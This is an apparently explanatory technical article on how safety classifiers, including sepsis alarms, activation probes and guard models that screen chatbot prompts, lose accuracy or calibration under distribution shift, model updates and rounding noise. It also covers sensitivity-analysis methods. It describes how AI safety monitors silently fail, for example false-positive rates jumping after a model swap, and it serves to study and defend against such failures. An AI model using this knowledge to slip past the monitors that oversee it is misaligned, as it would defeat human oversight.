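# Robustness of safety classifiers to shifts in their input features

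## What a safety classifier reads and how its inputs can shift

A safety classifier is a trained model whose output decides whether a system treats an input as dangerous. Hospitals run such models on patient records to warn of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. Chatbot companies run them on incoming messages to catch requests such as those for help with a cyberattack. The classifier reads a list of numbers, called input features, and turns them into one number that the system compares with a threshold. Its robustness is how well its verdicts and error rate hold up when the features differ from those in its training data.

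Such differences, called distribution shifts, can occur without an attacker. They can happen when a hospital cancels elective surgery in an epidemic, when a chatbot company opens its service to programmers or rewrites its content rules, or when an engineer updates the language model whose internal numbers the classifier reads. All of these break the assumption, which *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) states explicitly, that future inputs will resemble the ones on which the developers calibrated the classifier. Natural shifts like these are the main subject here. People who deliberately search for inputs the classifier fails to catch pose a related and harder problem.

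### From raw input to action

The Epic Sepsis Model version 2 is an alarm that runs inside a hospital's electronic medical record and works on a table of measurements. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) describes how it runs. Every 15 minutes, the model reads 66 features for each patient and passes them through a large set of small decision trees, whose outputs add up to a score between 0 and 100. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 40 does not mean a 40% chance of sepsis. Each hospital picks a threshold, the score at which an alert goes off, and Epic recommends starting at 25. The alert prompts a clinician to consider treatment.

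A text message has no ready-made measurements, so the features have to come from a language model. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, screened prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for cyberattack requests. Gemini splits a message into n tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token internally by a long list of numbers. Such a list is an embedding, and each of its coordinates is an input feature. A probe, meaning a small classifier that reads another model's internal activations, then does the rest. The simplest one they tested multiplies the numbers x for each token by learned weights w, averages over the tokens and adds a constant b:

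logit = (1/n) · Σ w·x + b

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit))

The second line converts the logit, which can be any number, to a score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds the threshold τ, the system can take a protective step instead of answering. A message's margin is the distance between its logit and the logit at the threshold. If τ is 0.9, the threshold logit is about 2.2, so a message with a logit of 2.5 has a margin of 0.3, and a fairly small change in its features could move it below the threshold. Averaging also makes each word count for less in a longer message, which is one reason long inputs cause trouble.

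Guard models take a different route to the same kind of number. A guard model is a language model trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, and it answers in words. To get a score, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, took the model's internal values z for the two possible answers and computed

score = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(unsafe) + e^z(safe)).

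This equals the squeezing formula above with z(unsafe) − z(safe) as the logit, so thresholds and margins work the same way for probes and guard models.

Choosing a threshold requires judging how serious each kind of error is. Kramár and colleagues chose the value that minimized a weighted average of error rates on validation data. The weights were 50 for false alarms on everyday traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on legitimate security questions. They also tested a system with two thresholds. Messages that score below the lower one pass, those above the upper one count as attacks, and a full language model classifies the rest.

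### Counting the errors

Tuttle and colleagues tested the sepsis alarm on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals, using the threshold of 25. The right-hand cells below are calculated from the 87.6% specificity they reported.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 650 | about 3,830 |
| No alert | 399 | about 27,070 |
| Total | 1,049 | 30,902 |

The true positive rate is the share of dangerous inputs that the classifier flags, here 650 of 1,049, or 62%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, here 12.4%. Because sepsis is rare, even that rate produces about six false alerts for every true one, so precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is only 14.5%.

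Unlike these figures, the AUC does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a random dangerous input scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The sepsis alarm's AUC was 0.86. A classifier with a high AUC can still miss many dangerous inputs when the threshold is set to allow few false positives. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to spot conversations in which a chatbot's answer could do serious harm. The probes reached an average AUC above 0.91 on datasets unlike the training data, but the best one caught 43% of those conversations at a false positive rate of 1%.

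Measured performance also depends on the unit of counting. The AUC of 0.86 comes from one number per hospital stay, the highest score in a set period. When Tuttle and colleagues evaluated the same model on the same patients hour by hour, the AUC fell to 0.62 and false alerts rose to 24 for each true one. Anyone comparing a classifier before and after a shift has to keep the unit fixed, or the effect of changing the unit may be mistaken for an effect of the shift.

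A classifier is well calibrated if its score can serve as a probability, so that 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Verdicts are sorted into bins by confidence, and the error is the average gap between a bin's average confidence and its share of correct verdicts, weighted by bin size. Liu and colleagues measured it for nine guard models, and the best of them on prompts still had an average error of 14.4%. Several gave most of their verdicts with a confidence above 90%. Newer models still have this problem, and *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports an error of 13.8% for Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models whose largest member was the best of all those tested at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones.

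A shift can change a classifier's calibration without changing how it ranks inputs. For example, if a shift adds the same amount to every logit, the order of the inputs and the AUC stay the same, but the scores no longer match the real frequencies, and the false positive and false negative rates at a fixed threshold both change.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write x for the features and y for the true answer, dangerous or harmless. Everything about a source of data is contained in the joint distribution p(x, y), which factors in two ways, as *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sets out:

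p(x, y) = p(y | x) · p(x) = p(x | y) · p(y)

The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor of the data distribution changes. Let p be the distribution when the classifier is built and q the distribution when it is used.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same, so q(x) ≠ p(x) but q(y | x) = p(y | x). Kramár and colleagues built such a shift into their tests. They set the threshold on everyday traffic that contained no coding prompts, and measured the false alarms on short messages using everyday traffic that contained only coding prompts. A harmless coding question is harmless in both sets, but a classifier may perform poorly on the kind of input that has become common.

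In a label shift, the share of dangerous cases changes, but dangerous and harmless cases each look the same as before (q(y) ≠ p(y), but q(x | y) = p(x | y)). Since the score depends only on x, the true and false positive rates stay the same, while precision changes. Real shifts are rarely this simple, as the sepsis data show. Sepsis occurred in 0.7% of stays by patients under 34 and in 7.0% of stays by patients over 69. If the groups had differed in no other way, the rates in the table above would imply a precision of about 3% for the younger group and 27% for the older. Actual precision was higher for the younger group, at 22.9% compared with 13.7%. Older patients without sepsis set off the alarm far more often than younger ones did, so p(x | y) had changed as well.

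In a concept shift, the meaning of "dangerous" changes, so q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x). This is common in content moderation, where one platform allows what another removes. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted texts into five tiers of severity and drew the line between safe and unsafe in three places. They measured Qwen3Guard's performance on prompts with F1, which combines precision with the true positive rate. F1 dropped by 19.2% from the strict line to the loose one, even though they had picked a new threshold for each. Part of the drop occurs because F1 falls as unsafe texts get rarer, and the benchmark is designed so that about half the texts are unsafe under the strict line and about a quarter under the loose one. For that reason alone, a classifier with a fixed true positive rate of 90% and false positive rate of 10% would go from an F1 of 0.90 to 0.82. The rest of the drop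 suggests that a guard model trained on one policy does not order texts by severity well enough for a new threshold to correct its errors.

Labels are the expensive part of monitoring, since somebody has to establish the true answer for each case, so it matters which shifts are visible without them. A covariate shift is: collect new inputs and compare them with the old. A label shift is visible only under an assumption. If p(x | y) really has stayed fixed, then the classifier's own outputs are enough to detect the change, as *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) explains. The share of inputs flagged, f, mixes the two rates in proportion to the share of dangerous cases, π:

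f = TPR · π + FPR · (1 − π), and so π = (f − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With the sepsis figures, a rise from 14% to 20% in the share of stays with an alert would mean that sepsis had risen from 3.3% to about 15% of stays. A pure concept shift leaves the inputs unchanged, so it cannot be detected from unlabelled data. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) finds that monitors that track how much each feature contributes to the output cannot detect it either. Training cannot prepare a classifier for every such change because, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out, the change happens outside anything the classifier could have learned from.

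In practice the three kinds of shift occur together. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts of the earlier Epic sepsis model as Covid-19 arrived. Within six weeks the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker, which is a covariate shift. More of them may also have had sepsis. In addition, hospitals had organized their response to the alarm around bacterial sepsis, so it was no longer clear that a viral case should count as the same condition. The study did not measure accuracy, and without labels the alert count cannot separate these explanations. When a combination of features never occurred in the old data, the old p(y | x) also has no value to compare with the new one. *General Quantification of Covariate and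 Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined in such cases, which a new disease could easily produce.

### Three questions that held-out accuracy leaves open

"Is the classifier robust?" is really several questions, and they call for different tests.

A label flip is a change in a classifier's verdict caused by a change in input that should not matter. For example, McKenzie and colleagues gave their probe a message from someone who had gone through "emergency exit doors" to collect a food delivery. The probe marked the message as high-stakes, but did not when the word "emergency" was removed. Finding a label flip requires pairs of inputs that differ in a known way.

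When the population a classifier is used on changes, its overall error rate matters more than its verdict on any single case. Verdicts can flip without changing that rate if as many wrong ones become right as right ones become wrong. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* compared a sepsis model's performance on intensive care patients from 2008–2010 and from 2017–2019. In the later group, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms per 100 patients.

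The action taken on a classifier's output can change even when nobody has shown that the classifier has become less accurate. The University of Michigan, for example, switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them. The action can also stay the same when a score shifts. In the two-threshold system for Gemini, a message whose score falls from the upper band into the middle one goes to a language model, which may still classify it as an attack.

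Developers most often report how a classifier performs on a random part of their data that they set aside before training on the rest. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes this result as support for a promise about average performance on future data from the same distribution. The result does not show how the classifier will perform on altered inputs or a new population, or what a hospital or a company will do with its alerts.

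In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used 18 public datasets to train probes that detect malicious prompts. Their AUC was 0.997 on held-out prompts from the same sources, but 0.912 when Fomin left out one whole dataset at a time and tested on that. For one dataset, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. A likely reason is that many of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a classifier can do well by recognizing a dataset's style. A second classifier identified a prompt's source from the same activations 89% of the time. But datasets that mix both kinds of prompt also showed large gaps, and removing 14 features that behaved like such shortcuts hardly changed the AUC, so Fomin does not claim that they cause the gap. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), a contest entry on safety classification, reports a larger drop for a fine-tuned multilingual model, from 0.834 in validation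 to 0.448 on the shifted test data.

Held-out results cannot show which of two classifiers is more robust. D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in their random seed. The models did equally well on held-out data but behaved differently under changed conditions. Fomin's probes were built on different language models. In ordinary cross-validation, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 and the one on Qwen-3.5-2B had 0.998. On a dataset of attacks hidden in the output of software tools, which neither probe was trained on, the Llama probe detected 98.9% of the attacks and the Qwen probe detected none.

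## Deciding how large a shift to test

Any classifier fails if its inputs change enough, so a failure under a stress test means little unless readers know how large the shift was and whether real inputs ever shift that far. Evaluators state the size in natural units, in standard deviations, as a fraction of a vector's length, or as an angle, and the same shift can look small in one measure and large in another.

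### Units for a shift

For physical measurements such as body temperature, the instrument's error can set the size of the shift. Suppose two thermometers measure the same patients, and the differences between their readings have a standard deviation of 0.3 °C. If both are equally imprecise, each has a random error of about 0.3/√2, or 0.2 °C. Adding random errors of that size to the recorded temperatures shows how often measurement error alone would change the classifier's verdict. A thermometer that always reads 0.2 °C too high needs a separate test, because it shifts every reading in the same direction.

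Shifts in different features cannot be compared in their natural units, since 0.2 °C is neither more nor less than 5 mmHg of blood pressure. Dividing each shift by the feature's standard deviation in the training data puts them on one scale. If patients' temperatures have a standard deviation of 0.8 °C, the thermometer's 0.2 °C error is a quarter of a standard deviation. Many classifiers make the same division before they apply their weights, so the weights act on shifts measured on this scale. But a standard deviation measures how much patients differ from each other, which may have nothing to do with how far a sensor drifts. A test shift of one standard deviation is therefore arbitrary unless a measurement supports it.

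The coordinates of an embedding have no natural units, so evaluators usually measure a shift relative to the whole vector. They divide the length of the change by the length of the original embedding, or they take the angle between the old and new embeddings. For small changes perpendicular to the embedding, the two measures agree, and a change of 1% of the length corresponds to an angle of about 0.6°. By the Pythagorean theorem, independent noise with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates has a total length of about σ√d, so even a tiny σ can produce a large change when d is large.

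Even the total length does not determine what happens to the verdict. If a linear classifier has weights w and its standardized features shift by a vector s, then

change in logit = w·s = ‖w‖ · ‖s‖ · cos θ

Here ‖w‖ and ‖s‖ are the lengths of the two vectors, and θ is the angle between the shift and the weights, not the angle between the old and new embeddings. Shire and Kim (2026) calculate in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* that a random direction in 4,096 dimensions has an average absolute cosine of about 0.012 with the weights. This means that about 1% of a random shift reaches the logit, compared with all of a shift along the weights.

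The effect of a shift also depends on whether it is the same for all inputs. Shifting every logit by the same amount leaves the AUC unchanged, but shifting each one by a different random amount makes the ranking worse.

### A reported collapse at 2%

*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a safety classifier keeps working after an update to the language model whose embeddings it takes as input. The researchers used 10,000 comments, half of them toxic, from Civil Comments, a public collection of news-site comments that crowdworkers rated for toxicity. They embedded the comments with two Qwen language models, taking each embedding of 896 or 1,024 coordinates from the last token and scaling it to length 1.

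They trained a logistic regression, the same kind of linear classifier as the simple Gemini probe, on 7,000 of the comments. Then they froze it and simulated a model update by altering the embeddings of 2,000 test comments in three ways, each with a magnitude σ: adding Gaussian noise to every coordinate, adding one fixed vector to all embeddings, and rotating the embeddings.

The AUC was 0.85 to 0.90 on unaltered embeddings. It fell by less than 5% when σ was below 0.01, but at σ = 0.02 it was about 0.50, no better than guessing, and it stayed there as σ grew. Accuracy dropped to 51.7%, while average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. The classifier made 72% of its errors with a confidence above 0.8, so a monitor that tracked average confidence might have missed the breakdown. Sahoo and colleagues call these silent failures. They describe σ = 0.02 as 2% of the embedding's length, or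 about 1°, and conclude that developers must retrain safety classifiers at every model update.

The stated size does not match the noise they describe. Gaussian noise of 0.02 per coordinate in 896 dimensions has a length of 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60. The embedding itself has length 1 and the noise is almost perpendicular to it, so the angle is arctan(0.60), or about 31°. The other two kinds of drift really are small at the same σ, as their formulas show:

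| Drift | Length of the change at σ = 0.02 | Angle at σ = 0.02 | Angle at σ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.60 | 31° | 77° |
| One fixed vector | 0.02 | 1.1° | 8.5° |
| Rotation | 0.03 | 1.8° | 13.5° |

Gaussian noise with a σ of about 0.0006 would turn an embedding by 1°. This σ is well within the range where Sahoo and colleagues found little damage.

The noise is also large when measured in standard deviations. An embedding of length 1 with 896 coordinates has a typical coordinate size of 1/√896, or about 0.033, and the typical standard deviation of a coordinate cannot exceed that. Noise of 0.02 is therefore at least 0.6 standard deviations for a typical feature, and more if the embeddings point in roughly the same direction, because they then vary less.

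Noise of that size could well harm a classifier, but the harm should grow gradually. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, gives a standard formula for bell-shaped scores:

AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

Here d′ is the distance between the average scores of the two classes, divided by the spread within each class, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Adding random noise with n times that spread divides d′ by √(1 + n²). For the AUC to fall from 0.85 to 0.80 at σ = 0.01, n must be about 0.7. The noise in a linear classifier's logit is proportional to σ, so at σ = 0.02 n would be about 1.4 and the AUC about 0.72. Scaling the noisy embeddings back to length 1 changes little, since it shrinks them all by nearly the same factor. The noise described would therefore not produce a sudden drop from above 0.80 to 0.50.

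The effect of the fixed vector is even harder to explain. The vector adds the same amount to every logit, apart from tiny differences that arise when the embeddings are scaled back to length 1, so it should barely change the ranking. Accuracy could still collapse because the threshold stayed fixed, but Sahoo and colleagues report that all three kinds of drift also lowered the AUC to between 46% and 52% at the greatest magnitude. They also report that rotation did slightly more damage than Gaussian noise, despite its much smaller angle. An AUC near 50% for every kind of drift would fit a processing error, such as embeddings that no longer line up with their labels, but the description of the method is not enough to determine the cause.

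The paper's theoretical argument does not imply a collapse either. It assumes a typical logit of 1 and a weight vector with norm √896, so the noise in the logit has a variance of 896 × 0.02² ≈ 0.36. The ratio of squared signal to noise variance is then about 2.79, and Sahoo and colleagues say that classification degrades to chance below about 3. But at a ratio of 2.79, the logit is √2.79 ≈ 1.67 standard deviations from zero, so noise changes its sign in about 5% of cases, compared with the 50% that chance would require. A logit of 1.73, which corresponds to the average confidence of 0.85 before the drift, would change sign in about 0.2% of cases.

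The calculation also leaves out the step in which the classifier divides each feature by its standard deviation. That step could multiply the noise thirtyfold or more, but the effect on the logit depends on weights that the paper does not give.

A second finding, that instruction tuning makes toxic text about 20% harder to separate from safe text, comes from comparing a base model with 0.6 billion parameters to an instruction-tuned model with 4 billion, so the difference could be due to size as well as tuning. Tsatsos compared base and instruction-tuned models of equal size in four families. In every family, a probe trained and tested on the instruction-tuned model separated harmful from harmless prompts better than one trained and tested on the base model, with an AUC 0.016 to 0.052 higher.

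Sahoo and colleagues warn that their simulated drift may not resemble the drift from a real update. They list the size of drift in production as an open question, but others have since measured it.

### Rounding errors

Some changes happen without any update. A computer rounds after each addition, so the sum of a long list depends on the order in which it adds the numbers. On a graphics processor, that order can depend on the batch size, the number of requests handled together. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different embeddings at busy and quiet times. Number formats with fewer digits make the differences larger.

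*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured the effect in three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The study used batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and three number formats, one 32-bit and two 16-bit. It trained 768 probes, each under one configuration, to classify the sentiment of film reviews or detect spam in text messages, and then tested them under the other configurations.

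In bfloat16, the coarser of the 16-bit formats, changing the batch size moved the last prompt token's embedding by about 1% of its length (the medians for the three models ranged from 0.5% to 1.3%). Across all the changes of batch size and format, 0.076% of verdicts flipped (about one in 1,300), and no probe's accuracy changed by more than 0.47 percentage points. When only the batch size changed and the model used 32-bit numbers, none of 201,960 verdicts flipped.

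The noise was small compared with most margins, so it changed the probes' classifications only in cases very close to the threshold. This was not because the noise happened to miss the directions the probes use, since it was largest in the directions in which the data vary most.

A change 1% as long as the input rotates it by at most 0.6°, which is near the 1° that Sahoo and colleagues name and about one-sixtieth of the Gaussian noise they describe. The two studies used different tasks, so they do not directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that a linear classifier with well-separated classes tolerates changes of about 1% to a fixed input. Neither shows that 1° of random drift breaks such a classifier. Safety probes may be less tolerant than Khatri's, because they often work on harder cases and at thresholds that allow very few false positives, where margins are smaller.

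Verdicts flipped more often once the models began generating text. Khatri had each model generate 20 tokens and applied probes to the embeddings of the generated text. At the 20th token, 2.8% of verdicts differed between two runs. The rate was 0.15% when the two runs had produced the same tokens at every point checked, and 12.9% when they had not.

The reason is that a language model's top two candidates for the next token often have nearly equal scores, so a rounding error can reverse their order. In this experiment, the model always chose the highest-scoring token from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000. In bfloat16, changing the batch size altered the first generated token in 2.1% of cases, about 15 times as often as it flipped a probe's classification of the same embeddings. After one token differs, the model continues from different text, and the probe then classifies that text instead.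 By the 20th token, the two runs had different tokens in 25% of cases.

In Khatri's counts, the generated text had diverged in about a fifth of the cases, and those cases account for roughly 96% of the flips at the 20th token. Later tokens were also harder to judge, so more of them were already near the threshold. To test the classifier alone, an evaluator should therefore save the generated text and run the same text through the model under each configuration.

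Most of these flips did not show up in accuracy, which changed by only 0.31 percentage points at the 20th token because new errors and corrections nearly cancelled out. Anyone who appeals a moderation decision or reruns an audit would still notice the flips.

### Model updates

Updating a model can shift its embeddings by almost nothing or by far more than rounding does. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos sent the same prompts through base models and their successors and compared the embeddings. After further training by reinforcement learning alone, the cosine between the embeddings was at least 0.9998, an angle of at most about 1°. Distillation, which trains the base model on the written reasoning of a stronger model, gave average cosines from 0.79 to 0.96, or angles from 38° to 16°.

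| Change | Angle between old and new embeddings | Effect on a frozen probe |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size or number format, same prompt (Khatri) | typically under 1° | 0.076% of verdicts flip |
| Reinforcement learning (Tsatsos) | about 1° or less | AUC changes by at most 0.002 |
| Distillation (Tsatsos) | 16° to 38° | AUC changes by −0.011 to +0.010 |
| Simulated Gaussian noise, σ = 0.02 (Sahoo and colleagues) | 31° | AUC falls from 0.85 to about 0.50 |

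The last two rows have similar angles but opposite results. The probes and tasks differ, and so does the kind of movement. An update moves related prompts in related ways, whereas independent noise moves each prompt separately. Much of the movement from an update may also be in directions that don't affect the probe's output. Angles between raw embeddings are also a rough guide, because a few coordinates with very large values can dominate them.

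Tsatsos also measured how far the safety direction, the line from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one, turned under distillation or instruction tuning, and found turns of 17° to 35°. If the turn were the only source of loss and the two classes formed round clouds, a frozen probe would keep cos θ of the separation between them after a turn of θ, or 87% at 30°. The probes kept 88% to 98% on the distilled models. Directions unrelated to safety turned by similar amounts, and the size of the turn did not predict the change in AUC.

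A deployed system can be unstable even when its AUC is stable. Shire and Kim trained probes on models with seven to nine billion parameters and on one smaller model, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then swapped in the next public version of the model. Across 18 such comparisons, the AUC never moved by more than 0.0058, but the false positive rate at least doubled in 10. In the worst case, replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with the chat version raised the false positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%.

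In one case the probe became too lenient. When version 0.2 of Mistral's chat model replaced version 0.1, the probe went from catching 73.8% of harmful prompts to catching 36.5%, while its AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

Most of the failures came from updates that turned a base model into a chat model. Updates between chat models or between stages of chat training did less harm, but Shire and Kim also used a different prompt format in that part of the study, so they do not attribute the difference to the kind of update.

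Their fine-tuning experiment shows why the length of a shift alone is a poor measure of its effect on the probe. They trained one model on either general instructions or safety data, then measured how far the average harmless prompt had moved, in standard deviations, and the cosine between that shift and the probe's weights. After 25 steps on general instructions, the shift was 28.9 standard deviations long and the cosine was −0.0013. After 100 steps on a safety dataset, the shift was 22.3 standard deviations long and the cosine was 0.035. The part of the shift that reaches the probe is the product of the length and the cosine, which was −0.04 for general instructions and 0.78 for safety data. Averaged over layers, the false positive rate was off its target by a factor of about 4.6 after the shorter shift, compared with 1.6 after the longer one.

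(A length of 28.9 sounds enormous, but spread over 4,096 coordinates it is about 0.45 standard deviations in each.)

### When the ranking itself gets worse

Updates do sometimes lower the AUC. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private data and prompts that a model should refuse, in 2,520 comparisons on two models. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, had little effect, with a median change in AUC between −0.002 and −0.006. Fine-tuning with small added sets of weights, known as LoRA adapters, had a median change of −0.037, and the AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of comparisons. The effect also depended on what the probe was meant to detect. Across all updates, the AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of the comparisons for private data, but in only 8% of those for prompts to refuse.

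Part of the disagreement with Shire and Kim may come from which tokens the probes read. Duan used the final token of the prompt, while Shire and Kim averaged over many tokens. Similarly, *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of probes for authorship, found that probes transferred between the base and final versions of a model with little loss when they read the tokens of the text, but only partly when they read the last position. Shire and Kim note that the models, data and amount of training also differ, and they do not explain the gap.

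A guard model faces a different risk because developers may fine-tune the classifier itself. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* reports that fine-tuning one guard model, Granite Guardian, on ordinary, harmless data reduced its refusal rate from 85% to 0%. No test that perturbs the original model's inputs would have predicted this drop.

The evidence supports checking a classifier after every update, but not retraining it every time. New probes trained on Duan's updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so the information was still in the embeddings. Using unlabelled prompts to learn a map from the new embeddings back to the old ones also worked, fixing all 111 cases that needed repair by Duan's AUC-based criteria. However, Shire and Kim found that with such maps, the false positive rate at the old threshold was often off by more than a factor of 1.5.

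To fix that, they recomputed the threshold from 1,000 stored harmless prompts, which brought the rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The detection rate can still end up lower than before; in the worst case above, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts with the new threshold, down from 39.6% before the update.

### Setting the size from measured differences

A developer who has both versions of a model can measure the actual shift by running the same prompts through each, instead of using artificial noise. The useful measurements are the shift's length in standard deviations, its component along the classifier's weights, and the classifier's error rates at the deployed threshold.

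To prepare for a future update, an evaluator can measure how much several past updates changed the scores and apply changes of the same size. Shire and Kim's results suggest varying both the average and the spread. They adjusted the scores of harmless prompts from before an update to match the average and spread observed after it. This reproduced the change in the false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 comparisons, while changing the average alone did so in 73%. In the 22 comparisons where the rate had moved substantially, adjusting both succeeded in 77% and adjusting the average alone in 41%, so a test that changes only the average would miss many of the updates that substantially affect the rate.

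The threshold determines how large a shift is dangerous. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average. Raising all scores by 0.3 standard deviations increases the false positive rate from 1% to 2.1%, and raising them by 1.3 increases it to 15%. At a threshold that flags 5%, a rise of 0.3 increases the rate to 8.9%, which is less than double. An evaluator who has no past updates to measure can calculate the smallest shift that would make the error rate unacceptable and compare it with the sensor errors, rounding differences or model changes that the system is likely to meet.

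## Measuring how much each feature moves the output

Shifts of the same size do more harm in some features than in others, so an evaluator who has chosen a size still has to find out which features matter. Sensitivity analysis measures how much each feature affects the output. Local methods make small changes to the features of one input, while global methods vary the features across the whole range they take in use, which usually requires many more runs of the classifier.

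A small linear classifier shows what each method yields. It reads three standardized features, so a value of 1 means one standard deviation above the training average. Its weights are 1.2, −0.8 and 0.4, and its bias is −0.5. For an input with the values 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2,

logit = 1.2 · 1.0 − 0.8 · 0.5 + 0.4 · 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.38

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.38)) = 0.594

With a threshold of 0.5, where the logit is 0, the classifier flags this input with a margin of 0.38.

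### Starting from one input

The cheapest measure is the gradient, the list of slopes of the output with respect to each feature. For the logit, the slopes are simply the weights. For the score, the chain rule gives

slope for feature j = score · (1 − score) · w_j

Since 0.594 × 0.406 = 0.241, the three slopes are 0.289, −0.193 and 0.096. Raising feature 1 by a tenth of a standard deviation would raise the score by about 0.029. In a neural network, one backward pass computes all the slopes and takes only as much computation as a few ordinary runs. Gradient methods therefore suit models with many inputs, as Iooss and Lemaître (2014) note in *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*.

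An evaluator who can see only the outputs can use finite differences instead, adding a small step h to one feature, running the classifier again and dividing the change in output by h. This takes d + 1 runs for d features. In the example, a step of 0.1 in feature 1 gives a slope of 0.286, close to the true value, but a step of 1 gives 0.235 because the score curve flattens as the score rises. A step much smaller than 1% of an embedding's length may measure rounding noise, because batch size alone can move the embedding by about that much, as Khatri found.

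A gradient measures sensitivity only very close to a given input. If the example's logit were 5, the slope of the score for feature 1 would be 0.008, although the slope of the logit would still be 1.2. Inputs with very high or low scores therefore look insensitive if the evaluator measures only the score. Decision trees cause a worse problem because their outputs move in jumps. The Epic sepsis alarm adds up the outputs of many trees, so the gradient of its score is zero almost everywhere. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025) warn in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* that tree-based models give especially poor estimates of gradients for this reason.

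A distance is often more useful than a slope. The flip distance is the smallest change in one feature, with the others fixed, that changes the verdict. For a linear classifier it is

flip distance for feature j = margin / |w_j|

The example's verdict flips if feature 1 falls by 0.317 standard deviations, if feature 2 rises by 0.475 or if feature 3 falls by 0.95. An evaluator can compare these shifts with measured errors. If feature 1 came from a thermometer with random errors of 0.25 standard deviations, about 10% of readings would be low enough to flip this verdict.

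For a nonlinear classifier, the evaluator has to search for the feature value at which the verdict flips. Bisection starts with two values that give different verdicts and repeatedly halves the interval between them, so ten runs locate a flip to within a thousandth of the starting interval. If the verdict changes more than once in that interval, bisection can miss the nearest flip. Measuring distances for single features also makes an input look more robust than it is. Moving all three features of the example together, in proportion to their weights, flips the verdict after a total change of 0.254. Ruling out every flip within a box of inputs requires a proof, since a search can always miss one.

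A one-at-a-time sweep varies each feature over its whole range while holding the others at their starting values. Raising feature 1 from −2 to 2 standard deviations raises the example's score from 0.04 to 0.83. The same change in feature 2 lowers the score from 0.92 to 0.31, and in feature 3 it raises the score from 0.38 to 0.75. The resulting curves show plateaus and reversals that can't be seen from a single slope. With ten values per feature, a sweep of d features takes 10d runs.

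However, a sweep misses interactions between features. Suppose an alarm goes off only when heart rate is high and blood pressure is low. A sweep that starts from a healthy patient changes one of them at a time and never sets off the alarm, so neither seems to matter. Sweeps also cover a quickly shrinking share of the full range as features are added. The shape that joins their end points fills a sixth of the range for three features and less than 1% for five. The method is still common. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017), a review of published papers, found one-at-a-time analyses in 16 of 65 engineering papers and 22 of 78 in environmental science, although few of the models in either field were linear.

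### Morris screening

The Morris method repeats one-at-a-time steps from many random starting points. At each one it computes an elementary effect,

E_j = [f(x with Δ added to feature j) − f(x)] / Δ

which is a finite difference with a large step Δ. Each repetition chains the steps together, changing one feature after another, so that d + 1 runs yield one effect for every feature. With r repetitions the cost is r(d + 1), and Iooss and Lemaître cite a recommendation of 4 to 10 repetitions. The evaluator then computes two numbers for each feature. The average absolute effect, μ*, measures overall influence. The standard deviation of the effects, σ, shows whether the influence depends on where the step starts.

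On the example's logit, every elementary effect of feature 1 is 1.2, so μ* is 1.2 and σ is 0. On the score, the slope for feature 1 falls from 0.30 at a logit of 0 to 0.05 at a logit of 3, so σ is above zero. A large σ can mean that two features interact or that the output responds nonlinearly to a single feature, and the method does not distinguish between the two. μ* averages absolute values so that positive and negative effects of the same feature don't cancel.

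Screening works well for discarding features. Francom and Nachtsheim tested the Morris screening method on a model with ten inputs that predicts the stress in a deforming metal. In 44 runs, it identified the same three leading inputs as a variance analysis with two million runs. But its scores don't measure each feature's share of the output's variance, and with only a few repetitions it can miss a feature that matters only in a small region of the input space. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes a variant that addresses the risk of missed features by using extra runs on those that appear to have little influence.

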